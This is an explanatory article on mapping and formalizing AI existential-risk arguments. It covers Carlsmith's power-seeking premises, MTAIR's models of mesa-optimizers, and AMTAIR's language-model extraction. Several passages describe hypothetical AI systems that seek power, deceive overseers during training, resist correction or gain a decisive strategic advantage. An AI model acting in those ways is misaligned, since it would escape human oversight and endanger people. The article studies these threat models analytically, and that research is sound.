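# Argument mapping and automated formalization of AI risk arguments

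## What it means to make an argument explicit

Argument mapping means drawing an argument as a graph whose nodes are claims and whose links show which claims support, oppose or influence others. Formalization goes further and restates the argument in a language with exact rules, so that a program can check the reasoning. When a program, today usually a language model, also does the restating, researchers call it autoformalization. Argument maps and formal logic are much older than the debate about the long-run risks of artificial intelligence, but that debate is a natural place to try them because most of its arguments exist only as prose and there is little to check them against.

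Nobody can safely test the claim that advanced AI may permanently disempower humanity, and anyone who waits for the outcome will learn the answer too late to use it. Expert opinion does not settle the question either. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from the AI research group AI Impacts, includes the argument that the median AI researcher or forecaster often puts the chance of human extinction, or a similar loss of power, at something like 0.4% to 5%. The list also gives the counterargument that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none, as far as AI Impacts knows, has demonstrated it for speculative events more than five years away. So a reader who wants to form a view has to identify the reasoning behind the claim and then judge it.

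### The basic terms

A premise is a claim offered as a reason for another claim, the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example: Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn; she does not own a Honda; therefore she owns a Saturn. The last clause is the conclusion and the other two are premises. The argument is valid, meaning its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Validity depends on the argument's form, not on whether the premises are true. The argument "All toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; therefore all toasters are time-travel devices" is therefore also valid.

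The toaster argument is not sound. A sound argument is valid and has only true premises. The argument "all tigers are mammals; no mammals have scales; so no tigers have scales" is valid, but its second premise is false because pangolins are mammals with scales. A false premise like this is easy to miss. An argument can also have true premises and a true conclusion but be invalid. All popes reside at the Vatican, and John Paul II resided there, but it does not follow that he was pope, since Swiss Guards live there too.

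These definitions fit deductive arguments, whose premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion. The premises of an inductive argument are meant only to provide some grounds for the conclusion, according to Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness*. Much of the reasoning about AI is inductive.

A restatement is faithful if it keeps the content of the original without adding to it or distorting it. Restating "AI may disempower humanity" as "AI will disempower humanity" is unfaithful. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their view of the conclusion. For a person who fears AI only because she expects it to resist being switched off, "AI systems will resist shutdown" is a crux.

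It is easy to make a reconstructed argument valid, but a valid reconstruction may still misrepresent what the argument's proponents think. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the complaint that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from the harms of today's systems. The first premise is that such talk has four effects: it raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion, lets companies frame that discussion around future risks, and turns legislators towards future developments. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows because the second premise was written to make it follow. But Swoboda and colleagues say that accurate interpretation of the critics is not their main concern, and they attribute the premises to no particular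 critic. The validity of their version is therefore no evidence that any critic holds it.

Writing out the argument is still useful because it lets readers check the first premise, that talk of catastrophe raised investment. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that it did. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry.

### Carlsmith's six premises

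Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did for the worry about AI what Swoboda and colleagues did for the complaint against it, with the difference that he was setting out his own view. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and the model of the world behind those plans is good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. In paraphrase, Carlsmith's premises are that by 2070:

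1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Given 1, there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Given 1 and 2, it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek or hold on to power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so, because of flaws in their objectives, and yet look attractive enough to deploy.
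4. Given 1 to 3, some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in such ways, with large effects (Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in total).
5. Given 1 to 4, some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. Given 1 to 5, that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to civilization.

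Carlsmith also attaches a credence to each premise, mainly so that people who disagree with him can locate the disagreement.

In Carlsmith's version, the word "given" makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the argument needs all six. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the premises under short labels (Possibility, Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking, Disempowerment, Catastrophe) and makes them unconditional, a change he notes. The result is easier to read but has a different logical structure. Its conclusion follows from the last two premises alone, which state that AI systems will disempower humanity and that this will be an existential catastrophe. The other four could be removed without making the argument invalid, and they serve only as reasons to believe that the disempowerment will happen. Thorstad's criticism does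 not depend on this difference, but a program that checks for redundant premises would give different results for the two versions.

Thorstad's criticism targets a crux of the argument. Defenders of the argument often appeal to "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for achieving almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek it. Thorstad separates several claims that this term can cover. One is that power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals. A stronger one is that the agent would pursue power for that reason. The argument needs the still stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue power to a degree that would, if they succeeded, permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad remarks that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away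 with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Carlsmith had anticipated such an objection. He replies that people seem moderate partly because power is hard to get. Few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. The point is fair, but it does not fully answer the bank robber example, because picking up the check harms nobody. Carlsmith himself counts ethical constraints among the things that hold people back. So the two writers disagree largely about whether the objectives of advanced AI systems will include such constraints, which is a much narrower question than whether AI is dangerous.

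### One step in four forms

Carlsmith's statement of instrumental convergence supports his third and fourth premises, and it is short enough to write out in several ways. In prose, it is roughly this. Suppose an APS system sometimes plans strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives, which are ones that lead it to act in ways its designers did not intend. Then "in general and by default" we should expect that, in some possible circumstances, it would also seek power in ways they did not intend, because power helps with nearly every kind of objective.

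Prose can include every qualification and show readers how confident the writer is. A program can search prose, and a language model can paraphrase or criticise it, but no fixed procedure can determine whether the criticism is right.

An argument map breaks the passage into separate claims and draws the links between them:

- A: The system sometimes plans strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives.
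- B: Power helps an agent achieve almost any objective.
- C: In some circumstances the system would seek power in ways its designers did not intend.
- D: Training has led the system to pass over plans that involve seeking power.
- Links: A and B together support C; D opposes C.

Claim D also comes from Carlsmith, who raises it a few paragraphs later as a possibility that would be good news. It is easy to lose track of in continuous text, but a map places it next to the claim it counts against. Once the claims are linked, a program can find which claims C rests on, which objections have no reply, and which claims lose their support if someone gives up B. This is trivial for four claims but not for four hundred. However, a link marked "supports" doesn't show how strong the support is, and the program can't determine it.

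For a stricter check one needs first-order logic, a formal language with names, predicates (expressions for properties and relations) and a small fixed vocabulary: "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some". Every formula has exactly one logical form. English gives no such assurance; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries", from which different things follow depending on who is visiting whom. Let APS(x) mean that x is an APS system, Misplans(x) that claim A is true of x, and SeeksPower(x) that claim C is true of x. The step then becomes:

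∀x ((APS(x) ∧ Misplans(x)) → SeeksPower(x))

The formula means that any APS system that sometimes plans in pursuit of problematic objectives would seek unintended power in some circumstances.

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. To test an argument, a user gives the solver the premises and the denial of the conclusion. If they cannot all be true, the argument is valid. For a particular system *a*, SeeksPower(*a*) follows from APS(*a*), Misplans(*a*) and the formula above, because adding "not SeeksPower(*a*)" produces a contradiction. Without Misplans(*a*), there is no contradiction, and the solver can return a counterexample, an APS system that has no problematic plans and does not seek power. (No program can decide every case in first-order logic, but a solver can easily decide one this small.) *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*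 (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of check on a simple example, in which the program Prover9 confirmed that all squares are shapes, given that all squares have four sides and all four-sided things are shapes.

A related tool is the proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, which checks a proof written by a person or another program and accepts it only if every step obeys the rules. Proof assistants are used mainly in mathematics, where proofs are long. One example in Mensfelt and colleagues is a 1987 olympiad problem, in which the task is to prove that no function *f* on the non-negative integers satisfies *f*(*f*(*n*)) = *n* + 1987 for every *n*. The language model Codex translated the problem into Isabelle's language by assuming that such a function exists and making a contradiction the goal of the proof.

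The formula omits the qualifier "in general and by default". Carlsmith describes an imaginary AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but it plans, cleverly and strategically, to supply only one, and it never considers a plan that involves seeking power. One such system makes the formula false but doesn't refute Carlsmith's claim, which he presents as an empirical generalization that allows exceptions. Replacing "for every" with "for most" would not be a simple repair, because first-order logic has "all" and "some" but no "most". More broadly, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes from earlier critical papers, including one by Thorstad, that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory general formalization of the claim that power is a convergent goal.

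A Bayesian network has room for exceptions. It is a graph without cycles in which each node has a table of probabilities, given the state of the nodes that point to it. From the tables a program can calculate how probable any claim is, and recalculate when someone learns that another claim is true or false. The smallest version of Carlsmith's step has two nodes, with an arrow from A to C, for some one APS system. It needs three numbers, and the ones here are invented purely for the arithmetic. Let the probability of A be 0.5, the probability of C if A is true 0.8, and the probability of C if A is false 0.1. Then

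P(C) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

The calculation also works in reverse. If we learn that the system would seek unintended power, the probability that it plans in pursuit of problematic objectives rises from 0.5 to 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89.

The network can represent the hedge "by default" as a probability below 1, in this case 0.8, although "by default" could also mean "unless somebody takes steps to prevent it" rather than "with high probability". Whoever builds the network must also supply the probability of unintended power-seeking in a system whose objectives are fine, which Carlsmith's sentence doesn't mention. The network also covers only one system at a time, while the formula covered all of them.

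### Three questions to keep apart

Solvers and proof assistants were made to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. On a formula of modest size, they are more reliable than a careful reader, and everyone gets the same result.

Logic cannot establish whether the premises are true, so no solver can determine whether training will remove the tendency to seek power or whether governments will react in time to early accidents. A false premise also does not make the conclusion false. Carlsmith points out that a catastrophe of the kind he describes could happen even if some of his premises fail. For example, people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Refuting premise 2 therefore removes one reason for concern but does not show that AI is safe.

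A formal version of an argument may not mean what the author meant. Mensfelt and colleagues are pessimistic about fully automating the check for this. A completely formal test of sameness of meaning seems impossible to them even in principle, because one of the two things being compared is informal. Carlsmith's "given" shows how a translation can change the meaning. He writes it with the vertical bar of probability theory, so premise 2 concerns how likely strong incentives to build APS systems are, supposing that such systems are feasible. The obvious translation into first-order logic is "if 1, then 2". But in that logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. A reader who is sure that nobody will be able to build APS systems by 2070 would therefore have to accept the translated premise, even if she rejects Carlsmith's original because she thinks the incentives would be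 weak if the systems were feasible. A solver would still pass the translated argument as valid.

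## Maps of the AI risk debate drawn by hand

An argument map is easy to confuse with a list of arguments or a causal model, and some of the largest graphs of the AI risk debate mix features of all three.

A list, such as AI Impacts' ten arguments, doesn't show how the arguments relate to each other. The number of arguments means little because, as *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* points out, different arguments for one position nearly always share assumptions. For example, two arguments that both assume AI systems will have goals of their own fail together if that assumption is false. A map shows the shared assumption as a single node with a link to each argument.

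A numbered argument is closer to a map. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a second complaint as a numbered argument, roughly as follows. AI can threaten human existence only through human frailty, so we can reduce the risk by reducing the frailty, which we have other reasons to do anyway. There is therefore little need to devote many resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues note beside each step which earlier lines it comes from, and these notes are the links of a small map. The map doesn't include objections. They call the last premise (that if all this is so, the takeover scenarios need few resources) open to debate, but in the text below the argument.

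*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) presents a causal model, in which links mean "brings about" rather than "is a reason for", as they do in an argument map. The model combines a fault tree, which traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that would produce it, with influence diagrams, which add human decisions that could change the odds. Each node of the tree is an event, such as an attempt to create an AI that improves itself, or a condition, such as the presence of technology that keeps the AI safe.

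Evidential and causal links can run in opposite directions. For example, smoke is evidence of fire, although the fire causes the smoke. In the two-node network from the previous section, learning that a system would not seek unintended power lowers the probability that it has problematic objectives from 0.5 to 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18, because the restraint is evidence about the objectives. If engineers instead make power-seeking impossible from outside, the probability stays at 0.5, because they have not changed the objectives. Reversing the arrow and adjusting the tables would give the same answers to every question about evidence, but anyone who read the reversed arrow as a cause would wrongly conclude that blocking power-seeking fixes the objectives.

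### The Cottier and Shah diagram

In August 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a diagram of the disagreements about AI alignment with a commentary. They thought the field had plenty of arguments for AI risk but too little analysis of why someone would favour one over another. The commentary covers fifteen hypotheses, each phrased as a question. In the diagram, arrows marked "Yes", "No" or "Defer" lead from hypotheses to other hypotheses, catastrophe scenarios and research approaches.

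One hypothesis, "Agentive AGI?", is that the first artificial general intelligence will be best modelled as a single agent pursuing goals. Artificial general intelligence here means a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. A reader who accepts the hypothesis has more reason to expect failures that nobody can recognise in advance, and so to want something close to a mathematical proof that a system is safe. A reader who expects a collection of specialised services instead has more reason to rely on trial and error. A third might withhold judgement because they think nobody has explained well enough what an agent is. Two researchers who disagree about whether to do mathematics or experiments may therefore find that their disagreement stems from a hypothesis several boxes earlier in the map.

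Cottier and Shah describe the arrows as flows of evidence or "soft relations", not logical implications, and advise readers to look at the reasoning beside an arrow before following it. They also left out premises that seemed important but uncontroversial within the field, such as the orthogonality thesis (roughly, that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal). Leaving these out makes sense in a map of disagreements, but a solver given only the claims in the diagram would find gaps in nearly every argument, and many of the missing premises would be ones that everyone in the discussion already accepts.

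Readers questioned some of the diagram's arrows in the comments under the post. One asked why an arrow ran from agentive AI to the scenario in which humans are economically outcompeted. One of the diagram's makers replied that he could not be certain of the original reason, because some months had passed and he had no detailed note. He had left out another possible arrow because the connection was not strong enough for the diagram's "clutter budget". A later reader noticed that no arrow led from "ML scales to AGI" to "Many powerful AIs", and guessed that the drawing tool had made such things hard to check. The diagram was made in Google Drawings, which does not distinguish arrows from other lines. A program that treated the boxes as data would have made it easy to search for hypotheses that lacked an expected connection, though someone would still have had to specify which connections to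 expect.

Another commenter pointed out that the diagram covered only technical questions. It had no box for the hypothesis that AI researchers will be careful by default, although people's views on that affect how much they trust trial and error. One of the diagram's makers agreed that this was a crux.

### The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) aimed to enlarge this diagram and turn it into a model that a computer could calculate with. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, which listed sixteen members, including Cottier. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the first year. Members from outside the laboratory started as volunteers and later continued with a grant. Starting in August 2021, the project published eight forum posts under the title *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*,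 both to inform other researchers and to invite their criticism. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022.

The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial program for drawing influence diagrams and computing with them. Most nodes are variables, which represent hypotheses, cruxes or quantities. Others are modules, which open to show a smaller graph. Small square nodes represent "and", "or" and "not". An arrow means that information about the first node changes the probability of the second. Some arrows also represent causes, but the team warned readers not to assume this. MTAIR is therefore not strictly an argument map or a causal model, and readers have to consult the accompanying post to learn whether a given arrow represents a reason or a causal mechanism.

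The model begins with analogies, for instance to human evolution, and with general beliefs about intelligence. These, along with trends in hardware, neuroscience and AI research, inform modules on how people might develop high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing that humans do. The next modules cover how quickly capability would grow after that point, what objectives the systems would acquire in training, and how much safety research would help.

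*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* describes the final outputs, which are two kinds of catastrophe. In one, a misaligned system or a coalition gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to neutralise any opposition. Since nobody knows how much power that takes, the team included a deliberately high threshold: a project that accounts for more than half of the world's economic output counts as having this advantage, even if it hasn't used force. In the other, there is no single winner. People lose control gradually, or suddenly when automated systems they depend on fail together, or they use AI to compete so hard that they destroy most of what they value.

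### One module from inputs to output

*Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization* explains the module on mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer is an algorithm that arises in training and searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained for. Suppose developers want a program that finds the way out of any maze, and every door in the training mazes, including the exit, is red. Training may produce a program that searches efficiently for red doors. Its skill would carry over to new mazes, but it would still be looking for red doors instead of the exit.

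The module's output is an "inner alignment failure", and it requires four things together:

1. The HLMI contains a mesa-optimizer.
2. The mesa-optimizer behaves well in training, but its objective would lead it astray elsewhere.
3. The mismatch is bad enough to make the system unsafe.
4. People fail to stop its deployment.

Three nodes feed the first step. The first is the type of HLMI, which matters because today's deep learning could produce a mesa-optimizer, while a software copy of a human brain would not come from that kind of training. The second is the general argument that a search algorithm will handle new tasks better than a collection of algorithms each tuned to one task. The third is a submodule for analogies, which starts from a prior probability and updates on current machine learning, firms within economies, and humans as products of natural selection. The submodule uses naive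 Bayes, which treats the pieces of evidence as independent once it is known whether the hypothesis is true. This assumption is generous, since someone who sees firms and humans as two illustrations of the same lesson would be counting that lesson twice.

The second step has only two inputs because the team had noticed little debate about it. The amount of detail in the map therefore reflects how much people argue about a claim, not how much depends on it.

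For the third step, the team used the 2019 diagram's hypothesis that a system which mostly accepts correction will tend to become more accepting of it. They added how harmful an unintended objective is likely to be and the possibility of deception. They compared a deceptive system to an employee on a trial period who works hard only until the job is permanent.

For the fourth step, the module calculates the chance that people fail to stop a dangerous deployment. They fail if they miss the danger or can't coordinate. Deception affects this step as well as the third, because a deceptive system is harder to recognise as unsafe. The map shows this shared cause as one node with arrows to both steps. Someone who listed the four steps and estimated each separately could easily overlook it.

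The output then passes to a module on whether the system resists correction, which affects whether people can fix problems as they arise. That module feeds into the chance of misaligned HLMI. Misaligned HLMI combined with a decisive strategic advantage leads to the first kind of catastrophe.

Most of the content of this MTAIR module comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The team read the replies to it but did not model them explicitly, so for this part of the debate, MTAIR is closer to a map of one position with its uncertain points marked than to a map of both sides.

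### What stayed a plan

The team finished a qualitative map, but parts were missing. A module on whether HLMI would act like an agent maximising some quantity was still in progress when the posts appeared, although this is an old crux and several outputs depend on it. The links from research programmes to safer systems were approximate, because the team was still working out how each programme was supposed to help. The team also criticised its own treatment of catastrophe in *Modeling Failure Modes*, calling the logic "more binary than we think is justified". It could not represent a world in which some systems are aligned and others are not, or recovery after a temporary loss of control.

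The team planned to get its numbers from experts. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains why they did not just send out a questionnaire. If respondents mean different things by HLMI, or reject the concept, the average of their forecasts has no clear meaning. So the team began with pile sorting, a method from anthropology in which a participant groups cards with terms from the field and explains the grouping aloud. They had tried it among themselves but not with outside experts, and the only way they had found to summarise the results was through long discussion. They also said that the planned interviews might teach them little and that the conceptual model might be worth more than any estimates. The 2022 summary report still describes software that "can incorporate" probabilities.

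Detailed questions may not be the right way to get the numbers from experts. In a 2026 exchange about a model of AI-enabled cyberattacks, one critic guessed that experts would do better if asked directly about the final outcome. Krys, replying for the modellers, said that experts in their workshops had found narrower questions easier to answer, but he acknowledged that whether the answers combine reliably into the final figure was still an open question. Workshops can help settle which questions experts find easier, since that is a matter of psychology. Whether the answers combine reliably depends on whether the graph is right, and a graph of the whole AI risk debate has far more places to be wrong than a graph of cyberattacks.

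### Three later models

Members of MTAIR eventually produced a quantitative model by narrowing the subject. *A Model-based Approach* presents an Analytica model of about 150 objects, centred on Carlsmith's argument. The user sets six probabilities with sliders or loads the estimates that Open Philanthropy collected from reviewers of Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median probability of an existential catastrophe is 9.15%, but individual estimates differ greatly. A few estimates are missing because the reviewer was reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem, and adjusting the sliders can't represent that disagreement.

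A specialist in modelling inference, who disclaimed any expertise in AI, filled in a whole Bayesian network alone, mostly from published estimates. The network gave a 1.68% (±1.25 percentage points) chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070, and 6.53% (±4.32) by 2100. The specialist argued for using a network because a simple chain of probabilities like Carlsmith's hides common causes. For example, the incentive to build advanced AI affects both whether anyone builds it and whether anyone deploys it.

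That point is sound, but the specialist's first example of hidden assumptions proves less than it appears to. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of being feasible and an 80% chance of being built if it is feasible, which gives a 24% chance that it is built. Now suppose there is a 60% chance of an incentive to build it, and that feasible AGI has a 90% chance of being built with the incentive and a 5% chance without it. The result falls to about 17%, and the specialist concludes that leaving out the incentive caused an overestimate. But 90% and 5%, weighted by the chance of an incentive, average 56%, not 80%, so the two sets of estimates contradict each other. If someone's 80% already accounted for weak incentives, adding the node would not have changed their result. Adding nodes is a good way to find conflicting estimates, but it doesn't by itself correct them.

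The third model started as a group project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, in 2026. The root of the group's tree was "Dangerous AI occurs". The branch on the AI's capacities divided into about a dozen nodes, while the branch on the external environment had only two, favourable human policy and a sustained capacity for development. The participant who took on the smaller branch came to think that the whole standard argument had this imbalance, covering the AI in detail but barely covering the world in which the harm happens. The commenter who said the 2019 diagram left out careful researchers had made a similar complaint. This complaint applies less to MTAIR, which has nodes for governments, laws and norms that might stop a project from amassing power, and for society's dependence on AI.

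The participant's replacement tree defines doom as AI making dangerous conditions worse faster than people can correct them. The probability of doom is the product of three probabilities: that the conditions can change, that AI can change them, and that they worsen faster than people correct them. The first two are hard to deny, so the result depends almost entirely on the third. The participant concedes that nobody can separate AI's contribution to the worsening from that of climate or geopolitics. The tree avoids many disputes about goals and agents, but largely by moving them into one node.

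### Use, labour and ageing

Each map's best-documented use is as material for the next one. MTAIR grew out of the 2019 diagram, and the Analytica model grew out of MTAIR. One reader had tried the 2019 diagram as a rubric for analysing technology companies, then started to rebuild it in a program for belief networks. In October 2021 the same reader asked whether the diagram was still relevant to anyone's active plans. MTAIR's members hoped to inform decision makers among effective altruists and others concerned with the long-term future, but in their post on elicitation they still left open whether the work would be informative.

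The makers of the Analytica model had in mind a more encouraging precedent, a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. A model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on one plan, which California then wrote into law. The parties had been deadlocked for decades, so the comparison has some merit. But they were deciding what to do with platforms that already existed. *A Model-based Approach* acknowledges that in the AI debate one expert may say 15% where another says 80%, and that some experts dispute the question itself.

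MTAIR took a literature review, consultation with outside researchers and more than a year of work by a team. In the *Preface* to a thesis on automating such models with language models, Meyer credits the team with proving that formal modelling of AI risk arguments was possible, "even if arduously manual". Meyer adds in a later chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, that Carlsmith spent months on his model, which covers one argument. Editing the full MTAIR model also required an expensive Analytica licence, and a reader who asked for the model was told it was available privately.

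Parts of the map were out of date almost at once. In the post on catastrophes, the team referred readers to two other posts for a more current account of takeover scenarios than the model contained. The evidence about present-day machine learning in the module on mesa-optimizers came from systems such as GPT-3 and AlphaZero. Replacing those examples is simple, but somebody then has to reassess how strongly each new system supports the hypothesis wherever the same evidence appears. A prose essay also ages, but its readers can see the date and discount its claims accordingly, whereas a model still computes an answer without any sign that its inputs are outdated.

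### Merging several frameworks

Much of the work was combining arguments that had not been written to fit together, which was difficult partly because of vocabulary. The MTAIR team chose the term HLMI because they found that people often read contested assumptions into "transformative AI" and "artificial general intelligence". They also expected that respondents to a survey about mesa-optimizers would interpret the questions differently, since researchers disagree about what the word covers, and that people not already worried about the problem could hardly answer at all. The AI Safety Camp participant had the same problem and concluded that the group had been assigning probabilities before agreeing on what it was talking about.

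Agreed definitions would not have been enough. Some disagreements are about numbers, such as the chance of superintelligence by 2030, and people who disagree in this way can use the same graph with different tables. Other disagreements are about which nodes exist and how they connect. *A Model-based Approach* reports that by some counts the field has as many as five partly overlapping worldviews, each with its own picture of the threat. It describes as "pretty much impossible" merging a step-by-step argument like Carlsmith's in any deep way with an argument from comparison, such as the claim that humanity may lose its position as the most powerful species. Its model instead lets the user weight each kind of argument and averages the results. Averaging is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but it combines only the conclusions, so it can't show that a premise in one argument contradicts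 a premise in the other.

Even two step-by-step arguments can be hard to combine. In Carlsmith's, catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold. The AI researcher Nate Soares instead lists things that must all go right for people to avoid catastrophe. If each claim has a single fixed probability, one can turn either version into the other by negating the claims. But the choice of version affects which claims people think of and which outcome they treat as the default. With Carlsmith's version, it is easy to overlook routes to disaster that skip one of his steps, while with Soares's it is easy to overlook the chance that people will muddle through without a plan. The makers of the Analytica model considered building both versions and comparing them in detail, but had built only Carlsmith's when they wrote about it.

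## Maps extracted by language models

Much of MTAIR's labour went into finding claims in texts and the links between them. Researchers in natural language processing call automating this task argument mining, and it works well on suitable texts. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.94 for finding the parts of arguments in a corpus of persuasive essays. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both omissions and wrong inclusions.) The paper also reports a score of 0.81 for sorting the links between parts into three classes on another corpus. Annotators had already marked up these texts, so the output could be checked against their annotations. A report like Carlsmith's is much longer than an essay and has no such annotations.

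Two projects have applied language models to arguments about AI risk. One turns a single document into a Bayesian network. The other compares several hundred podcast interviews to find where optimists and pessimists disagree.

### From a document to a network

In the master's thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (University of Bayreuth), Meyer (2025) set out to automate what MTAIR had done by hand. The system is called AMTAIR (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling).

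AMTAIR first removes a document's formatting and selects the passages that contain arguments. It then sends them to a language model (GPT-4 or Claude) with a long prompt. The prompt tells the model to identify the subject, list the variables, work out the causal links between them, write the result in a fixed notation, and check it. The model is supposed to reproduce the author's view of what causes what, not evaluate or improve it.

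The notation is Argdown, a plain-text format for argument maps. Each claim gets a name in square brackets and a short description, and an indented line with a plus sign introduces something that bears on the claim above it. In AMTAIR the plus sign always means "is caused by", so the output is a causal model and not an argument map. The thesis's chapter on the system, *AMTAIR*, demonstrates the step on a short passage. The passage predicts that artificial general intelligence will probably lead to rapid self-improvement, which could produce systems that seek resources and try to preserve themselves. Without solved alignment, it continues, this behaviour endangers humanity. With the descriptions reworded, the extracted map is:

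```
[Existential_Risk]: Humanity's survival and prospects are in danger.
  + [Power_Seeking]: AI systems try to gain resources and similar means.
    + [Intelligence_Explosion]: AI systems improve themselves very quickly.
      + [AGI]: People build artificial general intelligence.
```

The map gets the order of events right but drops a condition. In the passage, power-seeking endangers humanity if alignment remains unsolved, but the map has no node for alignment. Someone using the map could not ask how much solving alignment would help, which is probably the first thing they would want to know. The map also omits the words "likely" and "could", although the next stage should restore them as numbers. Meyer separated the two stages partly so that a person could correct the map before numbers are added.

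In the second stage, an ordinary program writes questions about how probable each claim is, both overall and under every combination of its causes. A claim with three yes-or-no causes has eight combinations. A language model answers the questions, and the answers go in braces after the claim, in an extension of Argdown that Meyer named BayesDown. From this text, a program builds the Bayesian network and draws it as an interactive diagram, with improbable claims in red and probable ones in green. The design is to fill in missing answers with the value that requires the fewest assumptions, which is 50% for a yes-or-no claim with no other information. That is not a cautious default for a claim like "humanity permanently loses power", though Meyer describes such values as conservative.

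Meyer first ran the procedure on a textbook example with three claims: it rains, the sprinkler is on, the grass is wet. This network needs seven numbers, but the program asks eighteen questions, because it also asks for probabilities that follow from the others. The surplus answers can contradict the ones that matter, and in the printed results they do. The overall probability of wet grass appears as 0.322 and that of the sprinkler being on as about 0.448. But the table also gives rain a probability of 0.2, and the sprinkler a probability of 0.01 when it rains and 0.4 when it doesn't. The overall probability for the sprinkler is therefore

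0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.322.

The two figures seem to have been swapped. The chapter calls the table coherent because each claim's probabilities add up to 1, but they would add up to 1 even after a swap. The error matters somewhat because the program uses these overall figures to label and colour the nodes.

The run on Carlsmith's report produced 23 nodes, 29 links and more than a hundred questions. Carlsmith's six credences answer only a few of those questions, so the language model had to supply most of the answers. For example, it put the chance that developers deploy a possibly misaligned system at 75% if the incentives are strong and the AI isn't deceiving anyone, and at 30% if the incentives are weak. According to Meyer, the model used Carlsmith's explicit estimates where it could and inferred reasonable values elsewhere. BayesDown has no field for recording whether a number came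 from Carlsmith or was inferred by the model.

The prompt for this stage, as printed, also contains an instruction to "estimate" the probabilities, with slots for the questions and the map but none for the source text. Unless the model received Carlsmith's report in some other way, it was working from the map and whatever it had learnt about Carlsmith in training. The finished network would then be closer to a language model's estimates based on a map of Carlsmith's argument than to Carlsmith's own view.

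### What Meyer measured and what remains to be done

The thesis's best-supported claim is that AMTAIR maps arguments faster than people do. Two people each took four to six hours to manually map a paper on how near-term AI could add to existential risk, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes. That comparison excludes the time spent writing the prompts, which was hundreds of hours according to the appendix *Prompt Engineering*, though the share of that time per document falls as more documents are mapped.

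The accuracy claims are harder to assess. An appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, lists as a finding an F1 score of about 0.75 to 0.80 for the structure of well-organised arguments, but doesn't give the number of texts tested. It also lists a proper benchmark among the things there was no time for. The chapter on the system is more cautious, leaving comprehensive validation to future work and summarising results as what an assessment "would likely reveal". It mentions a structural accuracy of 70–80% only as the level at which the system would start to be useful.

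Other passages could also be mistaken for results. The section "Red-Teaming Results" in the *Discussion* chapter only lists tests that somebody ought to run, such as giving the system circular or contradictory arguments. In the chapter on the system, Meyer calculates that compulsory safety certification would lower existential risk from about 5% to 1.2%. The calculation assumes that certification is 80–90% effective, a guess based on regulation in other fields, and it illustrates a use of the network without testing the network.

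In *Discussion*, Meyer also largely accepts the objection that automatic extraction misses the finer points of an argument. For example, a sentence might grant that current methods might achieve alignment, but add that economic incentives favour capability over safety so strongly that technical solutions alone look insufficient. A person sees at once that the second point limits the first, but the system may record two separate claims because it depends on explicit connecting words, which careful writers often leave out.

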